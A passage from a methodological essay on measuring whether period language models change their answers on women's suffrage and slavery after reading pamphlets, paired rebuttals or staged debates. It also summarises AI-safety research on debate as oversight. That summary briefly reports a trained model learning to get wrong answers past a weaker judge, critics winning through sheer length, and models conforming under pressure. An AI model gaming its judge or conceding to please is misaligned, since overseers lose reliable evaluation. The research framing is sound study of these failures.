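The second objection is that adding arguments for only one side has no natural stopping point, because the researcher can always find another pamphlet. The researcher therefore has to fix the list in advance, ideally by an outside rule, such as using every leaflet that one suffrage society published in 1912. They should then publish the whole curve, including any part where it falls.

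Fixing the list doesn't show that the case was good, however. In Geng and colleagues' reading condition, models moved towards conservative answers after reading conservative works and towards progressive answers after reading progressive ones, so the shifts reflected what the models had read rather than which side argued better. The researcher should therefore also run a series of anti-suffrage pamphlets of the same length. If these push the model as far towards no as the suffrage pamphlets push it towards yes, the curve mainly measures how easily the model follows what it reads.

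### How much fits into a period model

All of this assumes that the model can hold several pamphlets at once, and talkie can't. Levine and colleagues' report on the model gives no context length. The best figure comes from people who have converted it to other file formats. In *talkie-1930-13b-base-hf*, xiaoningwang works from the original code and gives 2,048 tokens. In *talkie-web-13b-base-tf*, xlr8harder gives the same number for talkie's modern twin. Opper's *Talkie 1930*, a commercial listing, gives 8,192, but the two conversions agree and are closer to the model itself, so 2,048 is the safer assumption.

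A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. If the question and answer take 100 tokens, about 1,950 remain, or some 1,460 words. That is about 15 percent of a 10,000-word pamphlet. Five texts would get about 290 words each, and ten would get about 145, the length of a paragraph. Geng and colleagues' shortest reading is 5,000 tokens, more than twice what talkie can take, so their findings on length cover only readings too long to test on talkie.

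Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM with a context of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 6,000 words after the question, or 60 percent of the same pamphlet. For cumulative exposure, this longer context may matter more than talkie's larger size.

Giving a model more text than its limit doesn't work by default. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) explains why, using LLaMA, an older Meta model with the same 2,048-token limit. LLaMA uses a number for each token's position, and its training included no position numbers above the limit. One fix is to scale the positions down. To reach 8,192 tokens, the software divides every position by four, so token 6,000 gets position 1,500, which is within the range used in training.

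Hobbyists have already extended talkie's context window. Raydev's *talkie-1930-13b-yarn32k-tf-GGUF* is a version of the base model labelled as handling 32,000 tokens, though with no test of how well it uses them. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* reaches 65,536 tokens through further training on records of modern software work, so it is no longer a period model in any useful sense. Anyone using an extended version should first check that it can answer questions about the beginning of a long text.

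Otherwise the researcher has to shorten the pamphlets or get them into the model some other way.

Excerpts keep the reformers' own words, and Grok's response to ten sentences suggests that a short selection can have much of the effect of a book. But what the test measures depends on which passages are selected. A researcher who knows which passages sound persuasive today will tend to pick those, so it's better to have someone else choose them, or to use texts that were short to begin with. Suffrage societies printed many one-page leaflets, and each contains a complete argument, which an excerpt often lacks.

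Summaries fit more arguments into the same space but lose the original wording. Talkie's chat version could write them, since Levine and colleagues included summarising in its training, though grading by a modern model may have influenced how it summarises. Summaries may also persuade less. In Geng and colleagues' research condition, where the models mostly collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, Grok changed 10.8 percent of its answers, compared with 27.2 percent after reading the books. Part of the difference may arise because web searches also turn up criticism of a book, but the result gives some reason to prefer excerpts.

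Further training has no length limit. The researcher trains the model on the complete pamphlets, saves a copy after each one and puts the test question to every copy, which gives another kind of cumulative curve. But the pamphlets now change the model's parameters, and the size of the change depends on settings such as how many times the model goes through each text. For comparison, the researcher needs a second model trained for just as long on unrelated pamphlets. Even then, the experiment measures how the model would have answered if its training data had contained more suffragist writing, rather than whether the arguments change its answer when they appear in the prompt.

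## Pairing each argument with its opponents' reply

Whether a model reads one suffrage pamphlet or ten, nobody in the context answers back. Paired exposure adds the opponents' reply.

Pairing each argument with its opponents' reply is useful because some arguments persuade only when the reader doesn't have the obvious reply in mind. If a model moves to yes after a suffrage leaflet and back again after one paragraph from an opponent, the leaflet worked by leaving something out. The move back may be sound reasoning, but the first update is then weak evidence that the leaflet's case is strong. So an update should count as responsiveness to reasons only if it survives the best reply available at the time.

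Pairing also reduces the risk that a base model is only imitating what it has just read. When the context contains both the reform argument and its opponents' reply, the model could imitate either side, so its agreement with the argument is less likely to be mere repetition.

An argument that still persuades the model after the opponents' reply hasn't been tested if the model couldn't follow that reply. The researcher should first present the reply alone and check that it changes the model's answers. If it doesn't, the model may have failed to understand it, or may already have absorbed the same point in training.

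### One argument in three formats

In June 1889 the novelist Mary Ward published a protest against giving women the parliamentary vote in a London monthly, the *Nineteenth Century*. It was signed by 104 women. *Advocates of Female Suffrage*, a New Zealand newspaper item, described them as "mostly distinguished as the wives of their husbands". The suffragists Millicent Fawcett and M. M. Dilke wrote replies, and the *Women's Suffrage Journal* printed others in July 1889. Many of those in the *Journal* are only a paragraph long, short enough for a model with a small context window.

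One suffragist argument started from local elections. Unmarried women and widows who paid rates (local property taxes) could already vote in them. Lydia Becker, who edited the Journal, argued that Parliament didn't need to devise anything new. It only had to extend the existing local system, which worked without friction, to parliamentary elections. A researcher can pair this ratepayer argument with its opponents in three ways:

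- *An opponent's text that doesn't address the argument.* Ward, in *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*, ends by calling the pursuit of "mere outward equality" with men vain and demoralizing, because it leads to rivalry between the sexes. This is a case against suffrage, but it has nothing to do with ratepayers.
- *A direct rebuttal.* Elsewhere in the same text, Ward welcomes women's local votes. Women know about schools, the poor and the sick, so they can judge these matters from experience. Ward argues that their normal experience can never equip them in the same way to judge foreign policy, colonial policy or major constitutional change. If that is right, the local vote is no precedent for the national one.
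- *A rebuttal followed by the reformer's answer.* The Journal reprinted a reply from *The Tablet*, a Catholic weekly, which asked whether the average pork-butcher or auctioneer had any claim to judge foreign policy either. The country had given such men the vote anyway, on the principle that those who wear the shoe should say where it pinches.

The difference between the first two formats matters because any hostile text might lower the yes rate. Both passages come from Ward, so the author and general style stay the same. If the rebuttal lowers the rate more than the other passage does, its relevance to the argument is a likely reason.

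The choice of answer also matters in the third format. *The Tablet* accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that women know little about foreign policy, but denies that voters need to. An artist whose letter the Journal also printed attacks Ward's premise instead. She wrote that she had no means of judging candidates for the parish or the school board, but was well aware of what her Member of Parliament did. To allow her the first vote and refuse her the second was, she wrote, "sheer inconsistent stupidity". A period model could rate one of these answers convincing and the other absurd, so both are worth running.

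Becker's argument, the abridged version of Ward's text that teachers now use and the paragraph from *The Tablet* total under 1,000 words, so they fit together even in talkie's context. They still need some trimming. Becker was answering a different part of the protest, its claim that women's suffrage would bring practical difficulties, and begins by quoting that claim. If the quotation stays in, the "reform only" condition will contain some of the opponents' case.

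### The two-by-two design

A researcher who tests only the reform text alone and the two texts together can't tell what the counterargument does by itself. The full design has four conditions. Here are invented results for the ratepayer argument and Ward's direct rebuttal, with log-odds in brackets:

| | No counterargument | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| No reform text | 20% (−1.39) | 12% (−1.99) |
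| Reform text | 50% (0.00) | 30% (−0.85) |

As before, unrelated text of the same length should stand in for whichever argument is missing. Three comparisons from this table are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | Change in log-odds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reform text alone against no text | +1.39 | Does the argument move the model when nobody answers it? |
| Both texts against the counterargument alone | +1.14 | Does the argument still make a difference when the reply is there? |
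| Both texts against no text | +0.54 | Where does the whole exchange leave the model? |

The case for pairing depends on the 1.14 figure. By this measure, the reform text keeps more than four-fifths of its effect when Ward's reply is present.

The net figure of 0.54 includes the counterargument's own pull towards no, which is −0.61 when the model reads it alone, so it doesn't by itself show that the argument lost more than half its force. It is the right number for other purposes, such as predicting how a reader of both texts would vote.

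If Ward's reply completely refuted the ratepayer argument, the model would answer yes 12 percent of the time after reading both texts, just as it does after reading Ward alone. If it answered yes 20 percent of the time instead, the ratepayer argument would still be adding 0.61 to the log-odds of a yes, enough to cancel the effect of Ward's reply. The argument would seem to have failed in that case, because 20 percent is also the baseline.

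The drop from 1.39 to 1.14 is the interaction between the two texts, negative this time, and it roughly measures how far the rebuttal addresses this particular argument. Ward's reply offers a separate reason against giving women the vote, their lack of experience in foreign affairs, which should lower the yes rate whether or not the model has read about ratepayers. It also disputes the inference from local votes to national ones, which has the most effect on a model that has just read an argument relying on that inference.

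If Ward's text had only the free-standing effect, the two texts' effects on the log-odds would add up, and the model would answer yes about 35 percent of the time after reading both. The further drop to 30 percent indicates a direct rebuttal. An opponent's text that is equally strong by itself but doesn't address the argument should leave the figure near 35 percent.

A difference of five percentage points is hard to detect with 400 answers in each of the four conditions. The standard error on the 1.14 is about 0.19, so the researcher can be confident that the argument still had an effect when paired with the reply. But the standard error on the interaction is about 0.25, as large as the interaction itself, and halving that error would take 1,600 answers per condition. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this sampling error.

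The design needs about three times as many conditions as single exposure. Ten arguments, each with its own rebuttal, need 31 conditions instead of 11: one baseline, ten reform texts, ten rebuttals and ten pairs. Ten more conditions, which add the reformer's answer to each pair, bring the total to 41.

### One writer presenting both sides

For decades, researchers have studied how people react to opposing arguments, but mostly by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided messages, in which the same advocate, rather than an opponent, brings up the other side's case.

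Allen's *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991) found that two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments persuaded people most. One-sided messages came next, and two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments did worst. Allen had expected, from one theory of persuasion, that the result would depend on whether the audience already favoured the message. The findings didn't support that and better fitted the "discounting hypothesis", which is roughly that people trust a speaker less if they seem to be hiding the other side.

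O'Keefe returned to the comparison in 1999 with a much larger review, covering 107 studies and 20,111 participants. A later set of 30 comparisons between ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without humour, or as a story or not, included the same data and covered 1,149 studies in total. The average differences in persuasiveness ranged from about zero to a correlation of 0.29, with a median of 0.10. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55 percent are persuaded after reading the better version and 45 percent after reading the worse one, a difference of 0.40 in log-odds.

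These effects are also unreliable. For 28 of the 30 comparisons, the range in which the result of a new study should fall (the 95 percent prediction interval) included both positive and negative values. A typical range ran from −0.16 to 0.37, so the version that works better on average will sometimes do worse. Knowing more about the audience or the content of the message hardly narrowed the range. The studies compare two versions of a message with each other, not with no message at all, so these results don't show that persuasive messages fail.

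If models are anything like people in this respect, one exchange can't show whether pairing generally weakens reform arguments. Ten thousand answers about Ward and the ratepayers would measure the effect very precisely, but only for that exchange. A researcher with a fixed budget should probably use more exchanges and collect fewer answers to each.

The findings on two-sided messages don't carry over directly to paired exposure, because a single advocate controls both sides of a two-sided message. *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage*, published in the Spectator on 1 June 1889, is an example. Its writer, who admired Ward's protest, predicts that Fawcett will "probably say" that such a well-argued protest proves women's intellectual claim to the vote, and then replies that the vote doesn't rest on intellect. The writer chose Fawcett's argument for her and worded it.

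Fawcett's own replies could be quite different from what an opponent expected her to write. In 1886 a Mrs Chapman wrote in the *Nineteenth Century* that women as a rule had no strong desire to vote. According to the Hawke's Bay Herald's *Women's Suffrage*, Fawcett answered with a list of notable women who had worked for suffrage, and added that she could easily have filled a page with names. The list is evidence about what women wanted, and doesn't depend on anyone's cleverness. In a paired test each side should speak in its own words, so the researcher should use the reply Fawcett wrote.

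For the same reason, Allen's result for messages that mention the other side without refuting it is a poor guide to the effect of placing a reform text next to an unanswered rebuttal. An advocate who raises an objection without answering it seems to concede it, but Becker conceded nothing when Ward published a protest. The discounting hypothesis also depends on how people judge a speaker's honesty, and a base model may make no such judgement.

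The research on two-sided messages is more relevant to the pamphlets, since reformers often quoted an objection to answer it. The researcher should separate these two-sided pamphlets from the rest before testing. Otherwise, only some of the "reform only" conditions will contain an objection and its answer.

### Fuller and Wayland on slavery

The suffrage texts come from many writers with different concerns. In a longer exchange from the 1840s, two people argue about one question from the same authority. Roberts describes in *Scripture in the Public Forum* how Richard Fuller, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, wrote to a Baptist newspaper in November 1844 to deny that slavery was in itself a sin. Francis Wayland, another Baptist minister and the president of Brown University, replied in eight letters, and Fuller answered with six more.

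The dispute has the steps that the third format needs:

1. Abolitionists held that slavery was always a sin, whatever the circumstances.
2. Fuller replied that in Leviticus 25 God allowed the Israelites to own bondmen and leave them to their children, and that the New Testament at least tolerated slavery. Something God permitted could not be sinful in itself, although the abuses of it could.
3. Wayland answered that God had given such permissions to particular people at a particular time, and revealed moral truth gradually. Paul, for example, taught the Corinthians only as much as they were ready to take in. The command to love one's neighbour ruled slavery out.

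Fuller then objected to setting human reasoning against Scripture, so the exchange also supplies a reply to the reformer's answer.

The letters are unusually useful as test material because Fuller and Wayland both accepted the Bible as the final authority, began their letters "My Dear Brother" and disliked the abolitionists' tone. If a model responds differently to the two men, a difference in manners is unlikely to explain it. Roberts quotes the historian Mark Noll, who considered the exchange one of the last serious one-on-one debates about slavery in the United States.

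They also expose a weakness in the idea of "the best answer available". Neither man persuaded the other, and Roberts attributes this to how each read the Bible. Fuller took its permissions literally and applied them to all people at all times, while Wayland looked for its general principles and expected the understanding of them to develop. Leviticus therefore comes close to settling the matter for a reader like Fuller, while a reader like Wayland already knows how to resolve the difficulty it presents. If a model keeps its updated view after reading the passage from Leviticus, that may only mean that it gives such passages little weight.

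The researcher can check this by separately asking the model about something else the Old Testament allowed, such as polygamy. If the model doesn't treat the permission as evidence that polygamy is acceptable, Fuller's rebuttal wasn't a strong test for that model, even if it was for many people in 1844.

Slavery is also a difficult subject to use because a model with a 1913 cutoff was trained on nearly fifty years of writing from after the United States abolished it. The model's answers probably oppose slavery already, which leaves little room for an argument to change them. A narrower question would be better, such as whether the Bible forbids slavery, because people kept disagreeing about that after abolition.

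The researcher also has to decide which version of the letters to use. *Domestic slavery considered as a Scriptural institution* (1845) collects Fuller and Wayland's letters in 254 pages, far too long for any of the period models' contexts. Its title page calls the text "revised and corrected by the authors", so a letter in the book may differ from the one its opponent answered. Before cutting out a passage and its reply, the researcher should compare both with the newspaper. For the abolitionists' position in the first step, it's better to take the reform text from an abolitionist or from Wayland. Fuller's letter states that position in his own words, as a doctrine that would send unrepentant slaveholders to hell, and an abolitionist might have put it differently.

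### False balance and the last word

One objection to pairing is that it can make unequal sides look equally strong, because a page from each doesn't show how many people held each view or how good their other arguments were. The campaigners of 1889 knew that numbers could persuade. According to the Women's Suffrage Journal for August, the *Nineteenth Century* followed up the protest with 28 pages filled mostly with names, while the suffragists had collected 2,538 signatures. The Journal complained that lists of names were taking the place of argument. That complaint gives some support to pairing, since signatures aren't reasons and leaving them out keeps the test on the arguments.

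A more serious worry is that the layout itself could affect the answer, because placing two opposing texts side by side suggests that the question is open. This would probably lower the yes rate of a modern model that strongly supports suffrage and raise that of a period model that starts at 20 percent. The researcher could then wrongly credit the reform argument for the period model's increase.

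To test for this, the researcher can run a pair of texts that state the two positions at the same length but give no reasons. If the model then answers yes 28 percent of the time, that is a rise of 0.44 from the baseline, so only about 0.10 of the net 0.54 would come from the arguments. The researcher can also try the format on a question that only one side could reasonably win. Flat-earth pamphlets circulated in Victorian England, and if a model becomes much less likely to answer that the earth is round when given one alongside an astronomy textbook, the format is creating doubt that the arguments don't justify.

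False balance is less of a problem for the 1.14 figure than for the 0.54 figure. The researcher can compare the full pair with a version that keeps Ward's rebuttal but replaces the ratepayer argument with a bare statement of the suffragist position. Both conditions then have two opposing sides, so the difference between them comes from the reasons in the ratepayer argument.

The other objection is that the model may favor the last text because of its position. With only two texts, the researcher can test both orders, although a rebuttal that begins by quoting its opponent reads strangely when it comes first. The third format is harder to balance because the reformer's answer to the rebuttal always has to come last.

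Suppose that adding *The Tablet*'s answer raises the yes rate from 30 percent to 42, a gain of 0.52 in log-odds. The rate may have risen because the answer dealt with Ward's point, or only because the answer was the most recent text. Replacing the answer with a restatement of the ratepayer argument, which has the same length and also comes last but doesn't address Ward's point, helps separate these explanations. If the restatement raises the rate to 40 percent, it accounts for 0.44 of the gain, and the reply about the pork-butcher adds only 0.08.

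## Staging a debate

In a staged debate, the exchange goes on for several turns. The ratepayer exchange ended with *The Tablet*'s answer to Ward only because the researcher had chosen three texts. An opponent could have replied that the pork-butcher might have to fight in a war he had voted for, while women would not, and a suffragist would then have had to answer that.

The main argument for this format is that each side has to answer what the other has just said. A suffragist who claims that most women want the vote can expect a demand for proof, and if she has none, the transcript given to the model will show it. In a paired test, the researcher has to find a period text that answers the claim, and may pick a feeble one without noticing. Debaters find their own material, so the result depends less on which arguments the researcher prefers. If the model still moves towards yes after an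 able opponent has replied several times, that is much better evidence for the reformers' case than an update from one pamphlet. An opponent's presence doesn't necessarily make the update smaller, since debate changed modern models' answers about as much as one-sided persuasion did in several of Geng and colleagues' comparisons.

A live debate gives the researcher less control because it produces different text each time, which makes it hard to trace a change in the model's answers to a particular argument. If the researcher saves the transcript, they can show it to fresh copies of the model with one exchange removed. If the yes rate is 45 percent after the full transcript and 35 percent without the exchange about taxes, that exchange added about 0.42 to the log-odds of a yes.

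### Four kinds of debate

The simplest kind uses the transcript of a real debate. The period model reads the transcript and answers the test question, and the update measures how the whole exchange affects a reader. The context doesn't need to include any modern text.

Alternatively, two modern models can argue from period sources while the period model judges. The researcher then needs to ask the judge both "who argued better?" and "should women have the vote?", because it may decide that the suffragist argued better and still oppose suffrage. Only the second question can show whether the debate changed the model's own view.

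The researcher can also have two copies of the period model argue assigned sides. This mainly measures which arguments and replies a model trained on text up to 1913 can produce. It measures persuasion poorly because a copy told to argue for suffrage will probably keep sounding like a suffragist, whatever it would have answered without that instruction. The researcher can instead measure the update in a third copy that reads the transcript in a fresh context. The debate itself may be weak, given how badly talkie's chat version did on Chronologic's writing tasks.

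In the fourth kind, the period model argues its own view against a reformer, played by a person or a modern model. This tests how firmly the model holds the view and shows what reasons it gives. It also uses debate most fully, because the reformer can answer the model's actual objections. If talkie says that wives would only vote as their husbands did, the reformer can respond at once, while a pamphlet might never mention that objection. But the model's refusals to concede stay in the context, and it may repeat them merely because they are there.

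### Blanchard and Rice in Cincinnati

*A debate on slavery* (1846), by Jonathan Blanchard and Nathan Rice, is a good candidate for the first kind of test. The two men, both Presbyterian pastors in Cincinnati, met there on 1, 2, 3 and 6 October 1845 to debate whether slaveholding is in itself sinful, and the relation between master and slave a sinful one. Blanchard argued that it is, and Rice that it isn't.

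Both men were strong opponents. According to the publishers' preface, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, Rice had written the resolutions on slavery that the church's General Assembly had recently passed, and each side regarded its speaker as its best advocate. Blanchard had been a travelling lecturer for the American Anti-Slavery Society. A crowd at Gettysburg silenced him with jeers and rotten eggs (Thompson, 2004, *Jonathan Blanchard*), but in Cincinnati both men could finish what they had to say.

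The debate's structure suits a test well because it has one proposition and each speaker keeps the same side throughout. The book's index to both men's speeches also makes it easier to find a claim and the reply to it. According to the preface, both men spoke with publication constantly in mind. Two reporters wrote up the debate, and both speakers then revised the report, so the book has the same drawback as Fuller and Wayland's corrected letters.

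The preface gives the total as twenty-four hours, while Wheaton College's *Famous Debates* gives sixteen. At 120 words a minute, even sixteen hours comes to about 115,000 words, nearly eighty times what talkie can hold in context and nineteen times what TypewriterLM can. Either model can therefore read only extracts, and each extract must include at least a claim, the reply and the answer to the reply. To keep personal taste out of the selection, the researcher could list every such exchange in the book, draw twenty at random and present each in a fresh context.

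The test question should be the one the two men debated. The preface describes their subject as slavery stripped of every circumstance not necessarily connected with it, so someone can condemn cruel masters and still defend the institution. Like the narrower question suggested for Fuller and Wayland, it gives a 1913 model more room to change its answer than a question about slavery in general.

The result of a single debate also depends on the skill of the two speakers. If Blanchard was quicker than Rice, a model's update towards his side would be partly due to that. Using other printed debates can help, such as Thompson and Breckinridge's *Discussion on American slavery*, which records five evenings of debate in a Glasgow chapel in June 1836.

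### How the rules of a debate change moral verdicts

A live debate needs rules about who speaks when, and these rules can matter as much as the arguments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this with 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. From 3,272 posts from early 2025, they chose those on which commenters disagreed most. The main debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

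For each dilemma, each model chose one of five verdicts and explained it. It could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds. Their instructions were to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

In the simultaneous version, both models answered without seeing each other's verdict for that round. If they disagreed, each then read what the other had written and answered again. The table shows the results as percentages of all dilemmas.

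| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Revised their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

(The second row adds up to 103, so one of its first three figures must be wrong.)

The revision rates understate the contrast because they include the many dilemmas on which the models already agreed. GPT and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas, and Gemini revised its verdict in 412 of them and GPT in six. GPT and Claude initially disagreed on 339, and Claude revised its verdict in 282 of them and GPT in 31. These debates alone would suggest that GPT-4.1 is nearly impossible to persuade.

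The sequential version gave the opposite impression. The models answered in turn, so the second speaker read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90 percent of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT spoke first, only 40 percent did, well below the 66 percent for independent answers. Reading GPT's verdict therefore seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed with the first speaker in roughly 90 percent of debates.

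The debate instructions alone changed Gemini's answers. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked it about the dilemmas with no debate partner, it blamed only the other party in about 27 percent of cases. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from its opponent, it did so in about 51 percent. That is a change of about 1.1 in log-odds, twice the update from the suffrage pamphlet in the first example. GPT and Claude changed much less. The baseline for a staged debate therefore has to use the same debate instructions without the arguments.

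### Inertia and conformity

To separate the forces at work, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = θ + φ + α·*S* + γ₁·*N*₁ + γ₂·*N*₂

- θ is how much this debater favours verdict *v* in general. GPT, for example, often cleared the writer.
- φ is how much this dilemma favours *v*, whoever is judging.
- *S* is 1 if the debater gave verdict *v* in the previous round and 0 if not, and α is its *inertia*, the extra weight it gives to its own last answer.
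- *N*₁ counts how often *v* came up in earlier rounds, and γ₁ is the debater's *conformity* to those verdicts.
- *N*₂ counts how many debaters have already chosen *v* in the current round, and γ₂ is its conformity to them. In simultaneous debate *N*₂ is always zero.

The probability of a verdict is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all five. Each coefficient is therefore a change in log-odds, and its exponential is the factor by which it multiplies the odds:

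| Odds multiplied by | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own last verdict (α) | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Each matching verdict in earlier rounds (γ₁) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Each matching verdict in this round (γ₂) | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

These figures explain how GPT could stick to its own verdict in one debate format and yield to its opponent's in another. Suppose it starts out equally likely to choose verdict A or B and never chooses the other three. If it speaks second and its opponent has just said B, the odds of B become 9.2 to 1, or 90 percent. Now suppose GPT has already said A and its opponent B. In simultaneous debate, GPT's inertia (2.12 in log-odds) outweighs the pull of the opponent's earlier verdict (0.26), and it repeats A 87 percent of the time. In sequential debate, the opponent says B again just before GPT answers, which adds 2.22 to the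 log-odds of B, and GPT repeats A only 41 percent of the time.

The names "inertia" and "conformity" are slightly stronger than the statistics justify. The equation has no term for a particular debater's opinion of a particular dilemma, so if GPT gives the same verdict twice for the same good reason, some of that will count as inertia. Each debater also read its opponent's explanation along with the verdict, so part of the "conformity" could be persuasion. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual debates, the contrasts between the models stayed largely the same, but the sizes of the estimates changed.

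The estimates also don't carry over from one model to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as inertial as GPT (2.29), but a verdict already given in the current round roughly halved its odds of choosing that verdict. Anyone who wants to stage debates with talkie will have to measure these effects in talkie itself.

### Whether debate helps a judge find the truth

AI safety researchers study debate for a different purpose: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this use in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks one. For this to work, it must be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

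Akbir Khan and colleagues found some support for this in 2024. Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up several such experiments, in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate helps less consistently when the debaters have no private information.

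The newest results are worse news for period models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. Human judges were correct 41.3 percent of the time before it and 57.6 percent after. They started below half because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief about the topic. A single adviser produced no improvement.

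Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 percent to 90.4. The three small judges, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, all got worse, though only one decline was statistically clear. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 percent to 47.5, no better than chance. Ranke-4B is the same size, and TypewriterLM is not much bigger. The length of the debates probably doesn't fully explain the declines, because each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, which is short enough even for talkie.

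Debate could also harden a view. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief, it chose the right statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. A period model's opposition to suffrage comes from training instead of an instruction, so a fair debate might either weaken or strengthen it.

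Two other studies help explain when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weak judge score a stronger model's answers only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. The model learned to get wrong answers past the judge when there was no critic, and adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

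### Why moral questions are different

All these experiments use questions with known answers, so a debate has worked if the judge moves towards the right answer. A researcher could treat "yes" as the right answer on suffrage, but the score would then measure persuasion rather than accuracy, because a debater who won by writing more would count as a success just like one who won with good reasons.

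The premise about lying doesn't transfer well either. Fuller and Wayland both believed what they wrote about slavery and the Bible, so neither was telling a lie that the other could expose. Debate can still help with the factual claims inside a moral argument. In 1913, people could check whether politics had broken up families in New Zealand since women got the vote, but not whether harmony at home matters more than equality. It would make sense to ask the period model about the factual claims separately, since those answers can be judged for accuracy.

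Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral and opinion questions and could measure only who won. All four debaters won more often when defending the view they already held. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying is harder, but a sincere debater can still be wrong, as Mary Ward was. In about 85 percent of trials, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question regardless of who argued it. Either that side was easier to defend, or the judge had largely decided before the debate.

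### When the debaters are modern models

A modern model playing a suffragist has been trained on text written after women won the vote. It may call the vote a human right in the sense of the 1948 United Nations declaration, or describe what happened in countries where women got the vote after the cutoff. A less visible problem is that its training data also reflects which arguments later generations found convincing. When the model plays an opponent of suffrage, the result may be a caricature, like the modern imitations in Chronologic.

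The strictest check is to let debaters speak only in quotations from a fixed library of texts dated before the cutoff, and to have a program confirm that each quotation appears there word for word. The drawback is that nobody in 1912 may have answered the exact point the opponent has just made, and the debate was staged to get exact answers. A compromise is to allow one linking sentence per turn in the debater's own words and to have a historian read those sentences.

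A debater who is limited to quotations can still use hindsight to choose them. To measure this effect, the researcher can replace the suffragist's quotations with random passages on the same point. If the update shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, most of it depended on the debater's modern sense of which arguments are good.

Unequal skill is easier to handle, because having the two debaters swap sides corrects for at least part of it. Suppose the period model decides for suffrage 70 percent of the time when debater X argues for it and 50 percent when debater Y does. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, and their average, 0.42, is the advantage of the suffrage side. The rest of the 0.85 comes from X's greater skill. Both sides also need the same word limit, given what happened in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, and should write their turns simultaneously, since the judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study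 favoured whoever spoke second.

Swapping sides can't remove a bias that both debaters share. Modern models generally support women's suffrage, and if they argue better for what they believe, the suffrage side gets the better advocate in both arrangements. The best comparison is an equally long extract from a historical debate on the same question. If the debate between modern models moves the period model much further than the extract does, the extra movement probably comes from the debaters.

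### When the period model loses the thread or gives in

Small models may not be able to follow a debate at all, and their confusion can look like openness to argument. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates against the three main models, Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdict in 45 percent of dilemmas, more often than any other debater they tested, but still failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 percent. The 70-billion-parameter version failed in only 8 to 15 percent.

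Keeping the debate short helps, because talkie can handle only about six turns of 240 words. After each turn, the researcher can check comprehension by asking a separate copy of the model who made a particular claim and what the other side replied. The researcher can also scramble the transcript so that replies come before the claims they answer. If the final yes rate stays the same, the model is probably responding to the mix of suffragist and anti-suffragist prose rather than to the exchange.

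When the period model takes part in the debate, it may also agree out of conformity. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, panels of three Claude judges discussed a debate they had read. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority switched sides 53.8 percent of the time, and those in the majority 5.1 percent. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1 and 8.2 percent. In panels of identical models, judges who were alone in holding the correct answer switched more often than judges who were alone in holding the wrong one. A reform debate should therefore never require agreement.

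The researcher should also record the model's private verdict before each of its turns, using discarded copies of the context as in cumulative exposure. Suppose that after three turns, the model tells the reformer in 60 percent of runs that women should have the vote, but says yes in only 30 percent of the private copies. From a baseline of 20 percent, the public update is 1.79 in log-odds and the private one is 0.54, so most of the apparent persuasion was agreement for the reformer's benefit.

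A private copy still has the conversation in its context, including any polite concessions the model has made. Two further runs can show how much this affects its answer. In one, a fresh copy reads the transcript as an exchange between two strangers and then answers the question. In the other, the reformer only restates the conclusion in every turn, which serves the same purpose as the control text that gives no reasons.

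## Does the order of the texts change the result?

Every format except single exposure puts several texts in one context, so they have to be placed in some order. An order effect is a change in the final answer when the same texts are presented in a different order. Primacy means that earlier texts have more influence, and recency means that later ones do.

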